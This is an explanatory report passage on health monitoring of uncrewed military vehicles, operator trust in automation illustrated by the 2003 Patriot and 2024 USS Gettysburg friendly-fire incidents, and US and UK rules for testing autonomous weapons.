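Ice on the tail would produce the same pattern as a faulty gyroscope, because the elevator would reach its commanded angle but affect the aircraft differently. A computer that responded by ignoring the gyroscope would lose a good sensor when it was most needed. Finn and Scheding give icing as an example of an external anomaly. They also mention ground vehicles stuck in wet mud, a problem that a monitor may detect but be unable to trace to a particular part.

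In *The Use of Prognostic Health Management for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems*, Glover, Cross and colleagues (2010) call a set of faults that produce the same symptoms an "ambiguity group". They propose that designers list the ways a system can fail, trace the effects of each failure, and choose sensors that distinguish the critical failures. Cost, weight and access limit how many sensors designers can fit. When the sensors can't distinguish between faults, the monitor can choose the most probable one, or designers can prepare a response that allows for the uncertainty.

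More sensors of the same kind do not help if they are all wrong at once. Glover and colleagues cite the B-2 bomber that crashed on take-off from Guam in 2008 after its air data system produced false airspeed readings. They want the monitor to use other evidence about the aircraft's behaviour, as a pilot does. A pilot expects to feel the aircraft respond when the flaps extend, and looks for a cause if it does not.

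### Estimating how much time is left

Health monitoring during a mission needs to estimate how much longer a failing part will last, because that determines what the vehicle can still do. The estimate is unnecessary when a mechanic is about to replace the part. Glover and colleagues give the example of a twin-engined drone on a search and rescue mission, where a bearing wears in one engine's oil pump. The monitor detects falling oil pressure and matches it to a pump failure. A model of how that failure develops then estimates the remaining time.

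Suppose the engine is expected to last another 25 minutes at its present power setting, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the base is 30 minutes away. If the errors in the estimate are normally distributed, the engine has an 84% chance of failing before the aircraft arrives. Reducing power might extend the estimate to 50 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, but lengthen the flight home to 35 minutes. The chance of failure would then fall to about 7%. Diverting to an airstrip 20 minutes away at the lower speed would reduce it to about 0.1%.

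In Glover and colleagues' design, the monitor works out such options and passes them to a mission planner or a person to decide, because it can calculate how much power the engines can supply but not how important the mission is. Once a survivor has been located, the planner might accept a high risk of losing one engine, since the aircraft has a second. It would then send the monitor a new power requirement, and the monitor would check whether the engines could meet it.

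The plan depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the standard deviation in the second option were 20 minutes instead of 10, the chance of failure before reaching the base would be about 23%, more than three times the figure the planner had used. Records of failed parts can help engineers check these estimates, but a new type of drone has few such records, and the wreckage of drones that crash may be unrecoverable.

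Some faults develop without any measurable trend, and the Reaper's logged data were normal until its engine failed. Honeywell inspected the engine in April 2025 but did not normally remove the cover of the fuel control unit, so it could have missed a damaged wire inside. The Air Force did not require a check flight after an engine change on this type of aircraft. A better inspection or a check flight was more likely to reveal this fault than a model that estimates remaining life.

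### Weight and power on small drones

Glover and colleagues report an early demonstration of health management combined with autonomous decision-making. In 2007, the British company QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence flew a BAC 1-11, a converted airliner that stood in for a drone. The airliner had plenty of room for equipment, but a drone that weighs a few kilograms can carry far less.

Extra weight reduces a small drone's endurance quickly, because the power a multirotor needs to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5. For example, if a 2-kilogram drone uses 200 watts and can hover for 30 minutes, a 100-gram monitor adds 5% to its weight and about 7.6% to the power it needs. If the monitor uses 5 watts, the total increase in power is about 10%, and endurance falls to about 27 minutes, whereas the same monitor would make no noticeable difference to a Reaper's endurance.

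In *Development of a novel Health and Usage Monitoring System*, Turjo (2023) built a monitor that could be added to existing small drones. The prototype's microcontroller sent readings from temperature and vibration sensors over Wi-Fi to an online service, which raised an alarm when a reading crossed a threshold. Turjo attached the prototype to an eight-rotor drone and used artificial heat and humidity to trigger alarms on the ground.

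The tests showed that the readings arrived and the thresholds worked, but not that the system could distinguish a failing motor from normal flight vibration. Turjo acknowledges limits in robustness and range. Relying on Wi-Fi would also be a serious weakness in a military version, because an enemy could jam the link and the drone would lose its alarms. A military drone would need to compare the readings with the thresholds on board.

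Software that uses sensors already on the aircraft adds almost no weight. For example, flight controllers commonly measure motor speed and battery current. If a motor draws more current than a model predicts for its speed, it may have a worn bearing.

Batteries are a good subject for prediction because they run down on every flight, which provides plenty of data. NASA researchers have flown a battery-life predictor on a small electric aircraft. In a simplified example, a drone with 120 watt-hours left that must keep 60 in reserve can fly for six more minutes at 600 watts. If a headwind raises the power to 900 watts, it has only four minutes, and the planner may have to turn it back at once. The calculation becomes harder as the battery ages and holds less than its rated energy.

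### Ships that nobody maintains

Weight is a much smaller problem for ships, but an uncrewed ship has to run for weeks or months between visits to port with nobody to change filters, top up oil or repair leaks.

The US Congress made the Navy's plans for large uncrewed ships conditional on a land test in which the main engines and generators had to run for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, without maintenance. Several diesel engines have since passed.

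One successful run is useful evidence but does not establish high reliability. If an engine runs for 720 hours without failing, the formula for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence only that its mean time between failures is at least about 240 hours. An engine with a mean of 240 hours would have a 5% chance of completing another 30-day run. To show with the same confidence that an engine has a 90% chance of completing 30 days, testers would need 29 successful runs without a failure. They could do this in a month with 29 engines, or in about two and a half years with one. Filters that clog or parts that wear would make longer voyages riskier than the formula suggests. A test on land also omits the rolling, salt and dirty fuel that an engine would encounter at sea.

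In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, christened *Defiant*, a ship about 55 metres long designed without the spaces and equipment that a crew would need. Its designers expected some machinery to fail during a voyage, so they provided enough spare capacity for the ship to keep working. DARPA wanted it to operate for up to a year without human maintenance.

Spare generators can make a ship much more likely to keep enough power. Suppose the ship needs two generators, and each has an 80% chance of lasting a year. With two on board, the ship has a 64% chance of finishing the year with enough power. With four, the chance rises to 97%, if they fail independently. But if there were also a 5% chance that contaminated fuel would stop all four during the year, the ship's chance would fall to about 92%, and adding more generators could never raise it above 95%.

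On a ship with spare generators, the monitor must determine how many still work and how much power they can supply, so that the planner can slow the ship or bring it home before too few remain. It does not have to prevent every generator failure. A ship has more time for this than an aircraft, but it can drift into danger if it loses all power. Even a successful year at sea would be only one trial of one ship, which is too little data to estimate how often such voyages would fail.

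### When every part is working

A mechanically sound vehicle can still do the wrong thing. In 2005, a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race of about 130 miles through the Mojave Desert, almost hit a building before people in a chase vehicle stopped it.

Residual tests may not detect an error of this kind. Suppose the software mistakes a driveway for the road and commands the wheels to turn 10 degrees right. The steering model predicts 10 degrees and the sensor measures 10 degrees, so the residual is zero. The engine, brakes and steering respond correctly while the vehicle heads for the building. A HUMS can also check that the software is running and that its processor is not overloaded, but neither check shows whether the decision was right.

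The people in the chase vehicle could recognise the mistake because they could see the building. A separate program with its own reliable source of position data could have done part of their job by comparing the vehicle's position with the boundaries of the course. Many military decisions have no boundary that a program can check so easily. If a drone mistakes a farm truck for a military one, its camera, engine and controls may all be working properly, and it may be exactly where its commander wanted it. A HUMS would report the drone as fit to fly. Monitors for learned components instead check the software's inputs and outputs for signs of trouble.

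The accident statistics are little help in estimating how often autonomous vehicles will make bad decisions. The Pentagon's 2003 breakdown of accidents had no separate category for such errors, because people still made most of the decisions. Drone boats have since collided during trials, and engine health records would not have predicted those collisions.

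## How far operators trust automation, from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When every part of an automated system works but its decision is wrong, the last safeguard is often a person who can overrule it. A person who trusts the system too much may not look for an error. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, while soldiers supervised it. Patriot is a crewed system of ground radars and missile launchers, but its operators, much like someone supervising an autonomous drone, had to decide, often quickly, whether to believe a computer's conclusion.

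### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The computer relied on the aircraft's flight path and its lack of response to identification friend or foe (IFF), the system by which military aircraft answer a radio query with a coded reply. The classification criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

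MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station displays its computers' conclusions as icons. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide. They fired at what was actually a Tornado jet, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

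The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Their encrypted IFF mode worked, but they did not have the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The Tornado's own IFF had a fault. Ground crew had tested it before engine start and the navigator had checked its switches, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The airmen had procedures for returning without IFF, but could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

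*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the US investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes, along with the broad classification criteria, the battery's isolation, the missing codes, the aircraft's route and the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and got little practice at identifying false alarms.

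### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made a Patriot radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found an F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to an aircraft carrier.

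NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found soldiers had violated launch procedures, though the investigation's public summary gave no details. Hawley argues that the crews did what they had been trained to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, a judgement Hawley considers hindsight. The investigation and Hawley could both be right, since soldiers can break a written procedure by acting as they have practised, but the public summary is too brief to show whether they are.

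The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile, and two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board blamed unreliable identification friend or foe (IFF), which exercises had already exposed, and poor sharing of information between air defence systems. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, and that this suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

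More control helps only if the operators are skilled enough to use it. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley, who had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, reports that the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

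The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot crews to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission. Hawley believes the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, although by then no more missiles were coming.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

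In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for both reactions. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. They also described abuse, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. The main remaining task is often watching for rare failures, which people do badly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described a Patriot operator's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

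Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain how trust leads to misuse or disuse. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, because an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do the job by hand. Trust draws on three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
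- Purpose is what its designers built it to do.

Patriot's operators had good evidence of its performance against missiles, but needed to know more about how it classified targets and what its automatic mode was designed for. If they had understood how broad the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were, they would have had a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where an operator would rarely have to worry about friendly aircraft.

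Trust must also vary with the situation. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time during a missile attack and 60% of the time among friendly aircraft. If the two situations are equally common, an operator who expects it to be right 80% of the time in both is nearly right on average. But the operator will overrule it too often during an attack and too seldom among friendly aircraft. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for the ability to distinguish such levels of reliability.

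### What experiments found

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, and reliance by recording how often they leave the automation on. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps by hand or automatically. The experimenters introduced faults and followed both measures over time. Trust fell most just after a fault and then more slowly, which an exponential curve describes well:

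T(t) = T₂ + (T₁ − T₂) × exp(−t/τ)

T₁ is trust before the fault, T₂ is the level at which trust settles, and τ sets how fast it changes. For example, if trust falls from 80 points towards 40 and τ is five trials, trust is at 55 after five trials and 42 after 15. During that time the operator relies on the automation more than its reliability justifies. A model of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in participants' reliance.

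Trust also recovers gradually after a repair, and sometimes not fully. Lee and See suggest that operators who switch to manual control no longer see the automation working, so they have no reason to trust it again. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the task.

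Other experiments tested whether people notice failures. Participants whose only task was to watch the automation detected almost all of them. Participants who also had other tasks tended to trust reliable automation too much and miss its failures, and experienced pilots did the same even when failures were rare. In one flight simulation, handing the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. In another experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected more failures (53.4%) than those who scored low (18.7%), so an employer could not easily have picked out the best monitors with a questionnaire.

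Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support parts of this account. Hancock and colleagues found in 2011 that a robot's performance and other attributes affected trust more than the characteristics of its user or surroundings did. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which found that human performance suffered most after a failure if the automation had been carrying out actions itself. This finding is a warning for supervisors of autonomous vehicles, which also carry out actions themselves.

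Few studies have followed military users of such automation in service. One exception is a study of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots and published the first year's results in 2017. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had worked reliably and saved lives, but remained somewhat sceptical. The interviews also suggested that a display cue warning of an approaching pull-up might change how pilots fly. A pilot who used the cue to judge how low to go would be relying on the system for something other than its purpose. Interviews can reveal such risks, but they can't show whether the pilots' trust in the system matched its reliability, because it seldom has to act.

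There is even less evidence about autonomous weapons. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) searched for research on the trustworthiness of these weapons and narrowed 10,354 publications to 45. More than half were position papers, which argue a case, and only a handful reported surveys or tests.

### Transparency and training as part of certification

Lyons and colleagues propose that certification cover the user's trust as well as the machine. Designers, testers and users would verify a system's trustworthiness by examining information about how it works, and validate it by training with the system in varied scenarios. Designers would have to be able to trace the system's behaviour to its code. The table applies the proposal to a drone.

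| Subject | What testers check | What users learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Whether the drone keeps to its goals in varied situations | What it is for and which goals take priority |
| Environment | Whether its sensors are accurate across the specified conditions | How weather or terrain changes what it can do |
| Task | Whether it performs to standard | What it is doing and what it will do next |
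| Reasoning | Whether its behaviour follows its programmed principles | Why it chose an action and why it might err |
| Teamwork | Whether control passes to a person at sensible moments | Who does what, and when it is safe to take over |

Training would begin with slowed-down scenarios and explanations, then get harder as the trainees improved. It would include failing communications, conflicting goals and wrong sensor data, so that users saw the drone near its limits. Patriot crews had little such practice before 2003. Hawley reports that the Army has since added incidents like the shootdowns to crew training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But similar mistakes still happened in later operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

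One objection to the proposal is that an explanation can make people trust a machine more without making it more trustworthy. Robinette, Howard and Wagner showed this with a robot that made mistakes while guiding people to a meeting room in a virtual building, then offered to lead them to an exit during an emergency. An apology or explanation right after the mistake had no effect on trust, but the same words restored trust completely when they came just before people decided whether to follow the robot. The robot's ability to find an exit had not changed.

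Experiments on a military task had similar results. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) tried to explain why people both overuse and underuse automated aids. In experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and others asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing it make errors, the students distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had learned why it might err. But learning this also made them trust and rely on the aid more when this was unwarranted.

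Lyons and colleagues cite the robot experiment themselves, as evidence that transparency takes more than giving reasons. They also keep the existing requirements for testing software, so a persuasive explanation could not make up for a failed test. Their scenarios could help to expose misleading explanations too, if testers record when users rely on the machine and not just how much they trust it. Suppose a drone makes 100 decisions in training, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and its supervisor can accept or correct each one:

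| Explanation given | Right decisions accepted, of 80 | Wrong decisions accepted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 18 |
| Informative | 76 | 4 |

Both explanations raise acceptance of right decisions equally, but with the persuasive one the supervisor catches only 2 errors instead of 10. A single score could hide this. If overriding a wrong decision always fixes it and overriding a right one always does harm, good outcomes rise from 70 without an explanation to 78 with the persuasive one. Certifiers would therefore have to count accepted errors and rejected right decisions separately, and give much more weight to accepted errors if those could kill someone.

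This answers the objection for situations that resemble the training. It is a weaker answer for rare situations, because a supervisor might learn to recognise the rehearsed errors and still accept a new one. Lyons and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the most promising software, such as neural networks, is among the hardest to explain. Their article proposes a method but does not test it, so whether it would improve calibration in service is unknown.

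### Health data and false alarms

A recent accident suggests that operators also need to know whether the equipment behind a decision is working. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces.

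The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members did not properly report the faults to their superiors, and those on duty did not know the system was not working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that IFF and a data link were working. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) instead emphasises too little joint training and poor teamwork.

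A calculation shows how much the missing information mattered. Suppose there is one enemy missile for every 50 friendly aircraft, missiles never answer an IFF query, and friendly aircraft fail to answer 1% of the time. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to stay silent, so silence raises the odds of a missile from 1:50 to 2:1. If the ship's IFF is broken, no aircraft appears to answer, so silence is not evidence of a missile and the odds stay at 1:50. A crew that does not know whether the IFF is working cannot tell which odds apply.

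Experiments suggest that people can use such information. In one described by Lee and See, pilots divided their attention better between raw data and a display predicting aircraft movements if they knew the display was only partly reliable. Lee and See also report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in separate controllers, so a warning about one part need not make an operator distrust the whole vehicle. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that participants in a simulated combat identification task relied on an automated aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

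But a display that showed the radar and launcher were healthy might have made the Patriot crews more confident in the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss. The investigators said other information on the *Gettysburg* should also have identified the jets as friendly, so a warning about the IFF might not have been enough. A health display should therefore show which conclusions depend on a failed part, for example by marking every silent aircraft as "IFF unavailable" instead of "no reply".

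False alarms can undo the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley say they are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often set alarms without considering how rare the fault is. When a fault is rare, most alarms from even a good monitor can be false, as in the earlier helicopter example. Operators who learn this from experience may stop responding, even to real alarms. Believing a false alarm is also dangerous. If a monitor wrongly reported that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF had failed, the crew would disregard the lack of a reply from a real missile and might not fire at it.

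Operators may cope better with false alarms they can predict, as they do with predictable faults. If a monitor gives false alarms mainly during heavy radio interference, for example, crews can learn to double-check it then and trust its warnings at other times. Testing the equipment directly avoids much of the guesswork. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. A successful exchange shows that the aircraft's equipment can answer, though it could still fail later in the flight. A drone's supervisor could make a similar check during a mission by comparing its reported position with a landmark visible through its camera.

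## Official rules and guidance for testing autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2025

The people who supervise a weapon usually have to rely on tests that others ran before they received it. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs those tests for weapons with autonomous functions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and still applied in 2025, before a 2026 order to rewrite it. Both versions cover only armed systems, so they do not apply to an unarmed surveillance drone, however autonomous it is.

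### What a weapon has to demonstrate

Both versions require verification, validation and realistic tests, together with training and doctrine. In the 2012 version, these measures were to "ensure" that the weapon worked properly. The 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence" instead, which is closer to what tests can provide. That confidence must cover three points:

- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
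- It completes each attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it breaks off the attack or gets more input from the operator.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target.

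The directive does not set a number for acceptable risk or sufficient confidence, so two programmes could apply very different standards and both call their confidence sufficient. A programme that requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements are unintended would need about 3,000 trial engagements without an error. A programme that requires only 80% confidence in a rate below 1 in 100 would need about 160 without an error.

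There are good reasons not to set a single number. A gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea carries a different risk from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. Testing alone also could not show that a weapon met a very strict number. But without a number, outsiders cannot tell whether an approved weapon met a demanding standard or a lenient one. The 2023 version requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so its drafters apparently expected some thresholds to follow.

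### Changes after fielding

The 2012 directive required regression tests after a software change. These repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not damaged critical safety features. Testers also had to look for new operating states and new transitions between them. For example, a drone might have four states (searching, tracking, attacking and returning), so a table of which state can follow which has 16 entries. An update that adds a fifth state, waiting without a radio link, expands the table to 25 entries, and testers would have to examine the drone's behaviour in the new state. If the update changed the transitions, the Pentagon's operational test director could order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

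This check works less well for a learned component. Retraining a drone's target classifier may change which vehicles the drone attacks without adding a state or a transition. The 2023 directive keeps the check and adds monitoring to identify when changes in the design or operating environment call for more tests. It also requires evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour, but every change weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

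### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its displays and switch it off, and that a monitoring regime is in place. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

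Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and non-lethal systems such as jammers used against equipment. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target objects and not people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations.

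A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode, with its crew supervising, would appear to qualify for the exemption. The exemption depends on the intended target, but the two friendly aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003 were not intended targets. Exempt weapons must still undergo the required tests.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version omits that exclusion from the waiver clause but still requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph. Its waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

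### The 2015 plan for accumulating evidence

The directive requires sufficient confidence but does not explain how to reach it. A Pentagon working group addressed that problem in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), which starts from the observation that nobody can test an autonomous system in every state and with every input. Ten conditions, such as wind, light and traffic, with five settings each, give about 9.8 million combinations. With 20 such conditions, testing every combination at one per second would take about three million years.

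The working group also noted that a vehicle's surroundings are hard to predict because people and machines nearby react to what it does, and that interactions between systems can produce emergent behaviour, which nobody designed. It added that testers had counted on human operators to compensate for software that handles surprises badly, but that an operator with only intermittent contact with the vehicle cannot do this reliably.

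The group also found that programmes wrote requirements too vague to verify, discovered errors late, when redesign was expensive, and could seldom reuse earlier results. In a 2012 report quoted in the strategy, the Defense Science Board wrote that the autonomy then in service had bypassed formal testing because of the urgent demands of recent wars.

The group's answer was to gather evidence at every stage of development and carry it forward. An uncrewed patrol boat that must avoid other vessels could go through the following stages:

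1. Engineers write a precise requirement, such as staying at least 200 metres from any anchored vessel in waves up to two metres high.
2. They calculate that the boat needs 150 metres to stop, so its sensors must detect an anchored vessel at least 350 metres away.
3. They simulate thousands of encounters and find that detection is worst in heavy rain at night.
4. Testers measure the detection range at sea, with most of their trials in rain and darkness.
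5. Sailors use the boat on realistic patrols, and its logs continue to add evidence once it is in service.

Testers use the results of each stage to decide where to concentrate in the next. They do most of the testing before the complete boat reaches a test range, and they use the final trials to check the accumulated evidence instead of starting again.

Evidence from an early stage remains valid only while its assumptions hold. If the builder later fits a cheaper radar with a range of 300 metres, simulations that assumed 350 metres no longer describe the boat. The working group acknowledged that effective methods for recording and reusing results remained "elusive". It also hoped that an autonomous system's past performance could serve as precedent, much as past rulings do in case law. That hope is hard to reconcile with the earlier calculations on software updates.

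### Judging decisions as well as outcomes

A trial can end well by luck, so its outcome is weak evidence about the decision behind it. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, proposed examining the machine's internal decision process. They divided a decision into perception, which turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings; reasoning, which works out what that picture implies, such as where another vessel is heading; and selection, which picks a course of action.

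Testers record what the machine concluded at each stage and compare it with what was true or sensible. In an invented trial, the patrol boat meets a fishing boat at night:

| Stage | What the patrol boat concluded | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is a buoy ahead to the right | Wrong: it is a fishing boat on a crossing course |
| Reasoning | The object will stay where it is | Correct for a buoy |
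| Selection | Hold course and speed | Sensible if the object stays put |

The fishing boat then happens to stop to haul in a net, and the two pass 300 metres apart. A tester who looked only at the distance would record a success, but the log shows a bad decision that could have caused a collision. Engineers can also tell from the log that they should correct only the perception software.

This method can also find problems with far fewer trials. Suppose the patrol boat mistakes 5% of crossing vessels for buoys, and one such mistake in 50 leads to a collision. In 100 encounters, testers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one misidentified vessel but only a 10% chance of seeing a collision.

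Diagnosis also shows whether a fault can be fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects moving objects by the frequency shift in their echoes. If it misses fast vehicles, engineers built it wrong and should be able to correct it. If it misses slow vehicles, engineers can reduce the misses only by accepting more false alarms. A stationary vehicle may look exactly like a background object to the radar, in which case no adjustment will help.

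A readable record is hard to obtain. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine's internal picture of the world may look nothing like a person's, and that some AI systems do not separate the three stages cleanly. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, call the necessary measurements "cognitive instrumentation". They warn that the measurements alone do not explain the system's behaviour, since a list of the numbers inside a neural network does not reveal that it recognises cats by their ears. Testers also have to decide which errors matter. A patrol boat that mistakes a fishing boat for a ferry may do no harm if it would avoid both in the same way.

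### The guidance of 2024 and 2025

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) turned some of these ideas into procedures. This manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or not. It requires testers to keep a set of test data that they never share with developers, so that nobody can tune the software to pass. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly. The manual concentrates on software that learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

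The Department of Defense's nonbinding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends methods including cognitive instrumentation, adversarial testing and task-by-task certification. It notes that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to its designers, developers and testers.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers AI throughout the ministry, from autonomous vehicles to personnel software. Like the American directive, it sets no numerical scale, and requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Testers must demonstrate acceptable behaviour throughout the operating envelope, including at its edges, and safe behaviour outside it. After retraining, they must test old abilities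 as well as new ones, because software can lose one ability when it learns another.

JSP 936 also permits an argument by comparison. For example, if software replaces a human route planner, its developer may argue that its risk is no greater than the human's. This gives the developer a practical target, but someone must first measure how often human planners fail in the same conditions.

The policy rules out AI whose behaviour is too uncertain, but a project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the added risk. The cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "ideal end state". Much therefore depends on the officials who apply it. UK Defence Journal reports that by 2025 every major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. Outsiders cannot easily check how these officers assess risk, because the ministry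 has not published its risk assessment toolkit, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page on a military ethics website.

### What each document requires after fielding

| Document | What to watch | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Changes to the weapon itself | Regression tests and tests of new states |
| US directive, 2023 | Changes in design, surroundings, data inputs and use | More tests when needed to keep confidence sufficient |
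| US manual, 2024 | Performance in service and drift in input data | Tests triggered by criteria set in advance; alerts, shutdown or return to an earlier version |
| US guidebook, 2025 | Performance after acceptance | Further testing, as recommended practice |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Whether conditions stay within the operating envelope and performance stays acceptable | Expert checks on outputs behind risky decisions; renewed assurance after modification |

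Data drift occurs when the inputs in service no longer resemble those used in training and tests, as when a boat trained in the Baltic moves to the Persian Gulf. The 2024 manual gives the most specific guidance on what to do when performance falls. JSP 936 is clearer about the duty to continue monitoring, but it lets the frequency depend on context.

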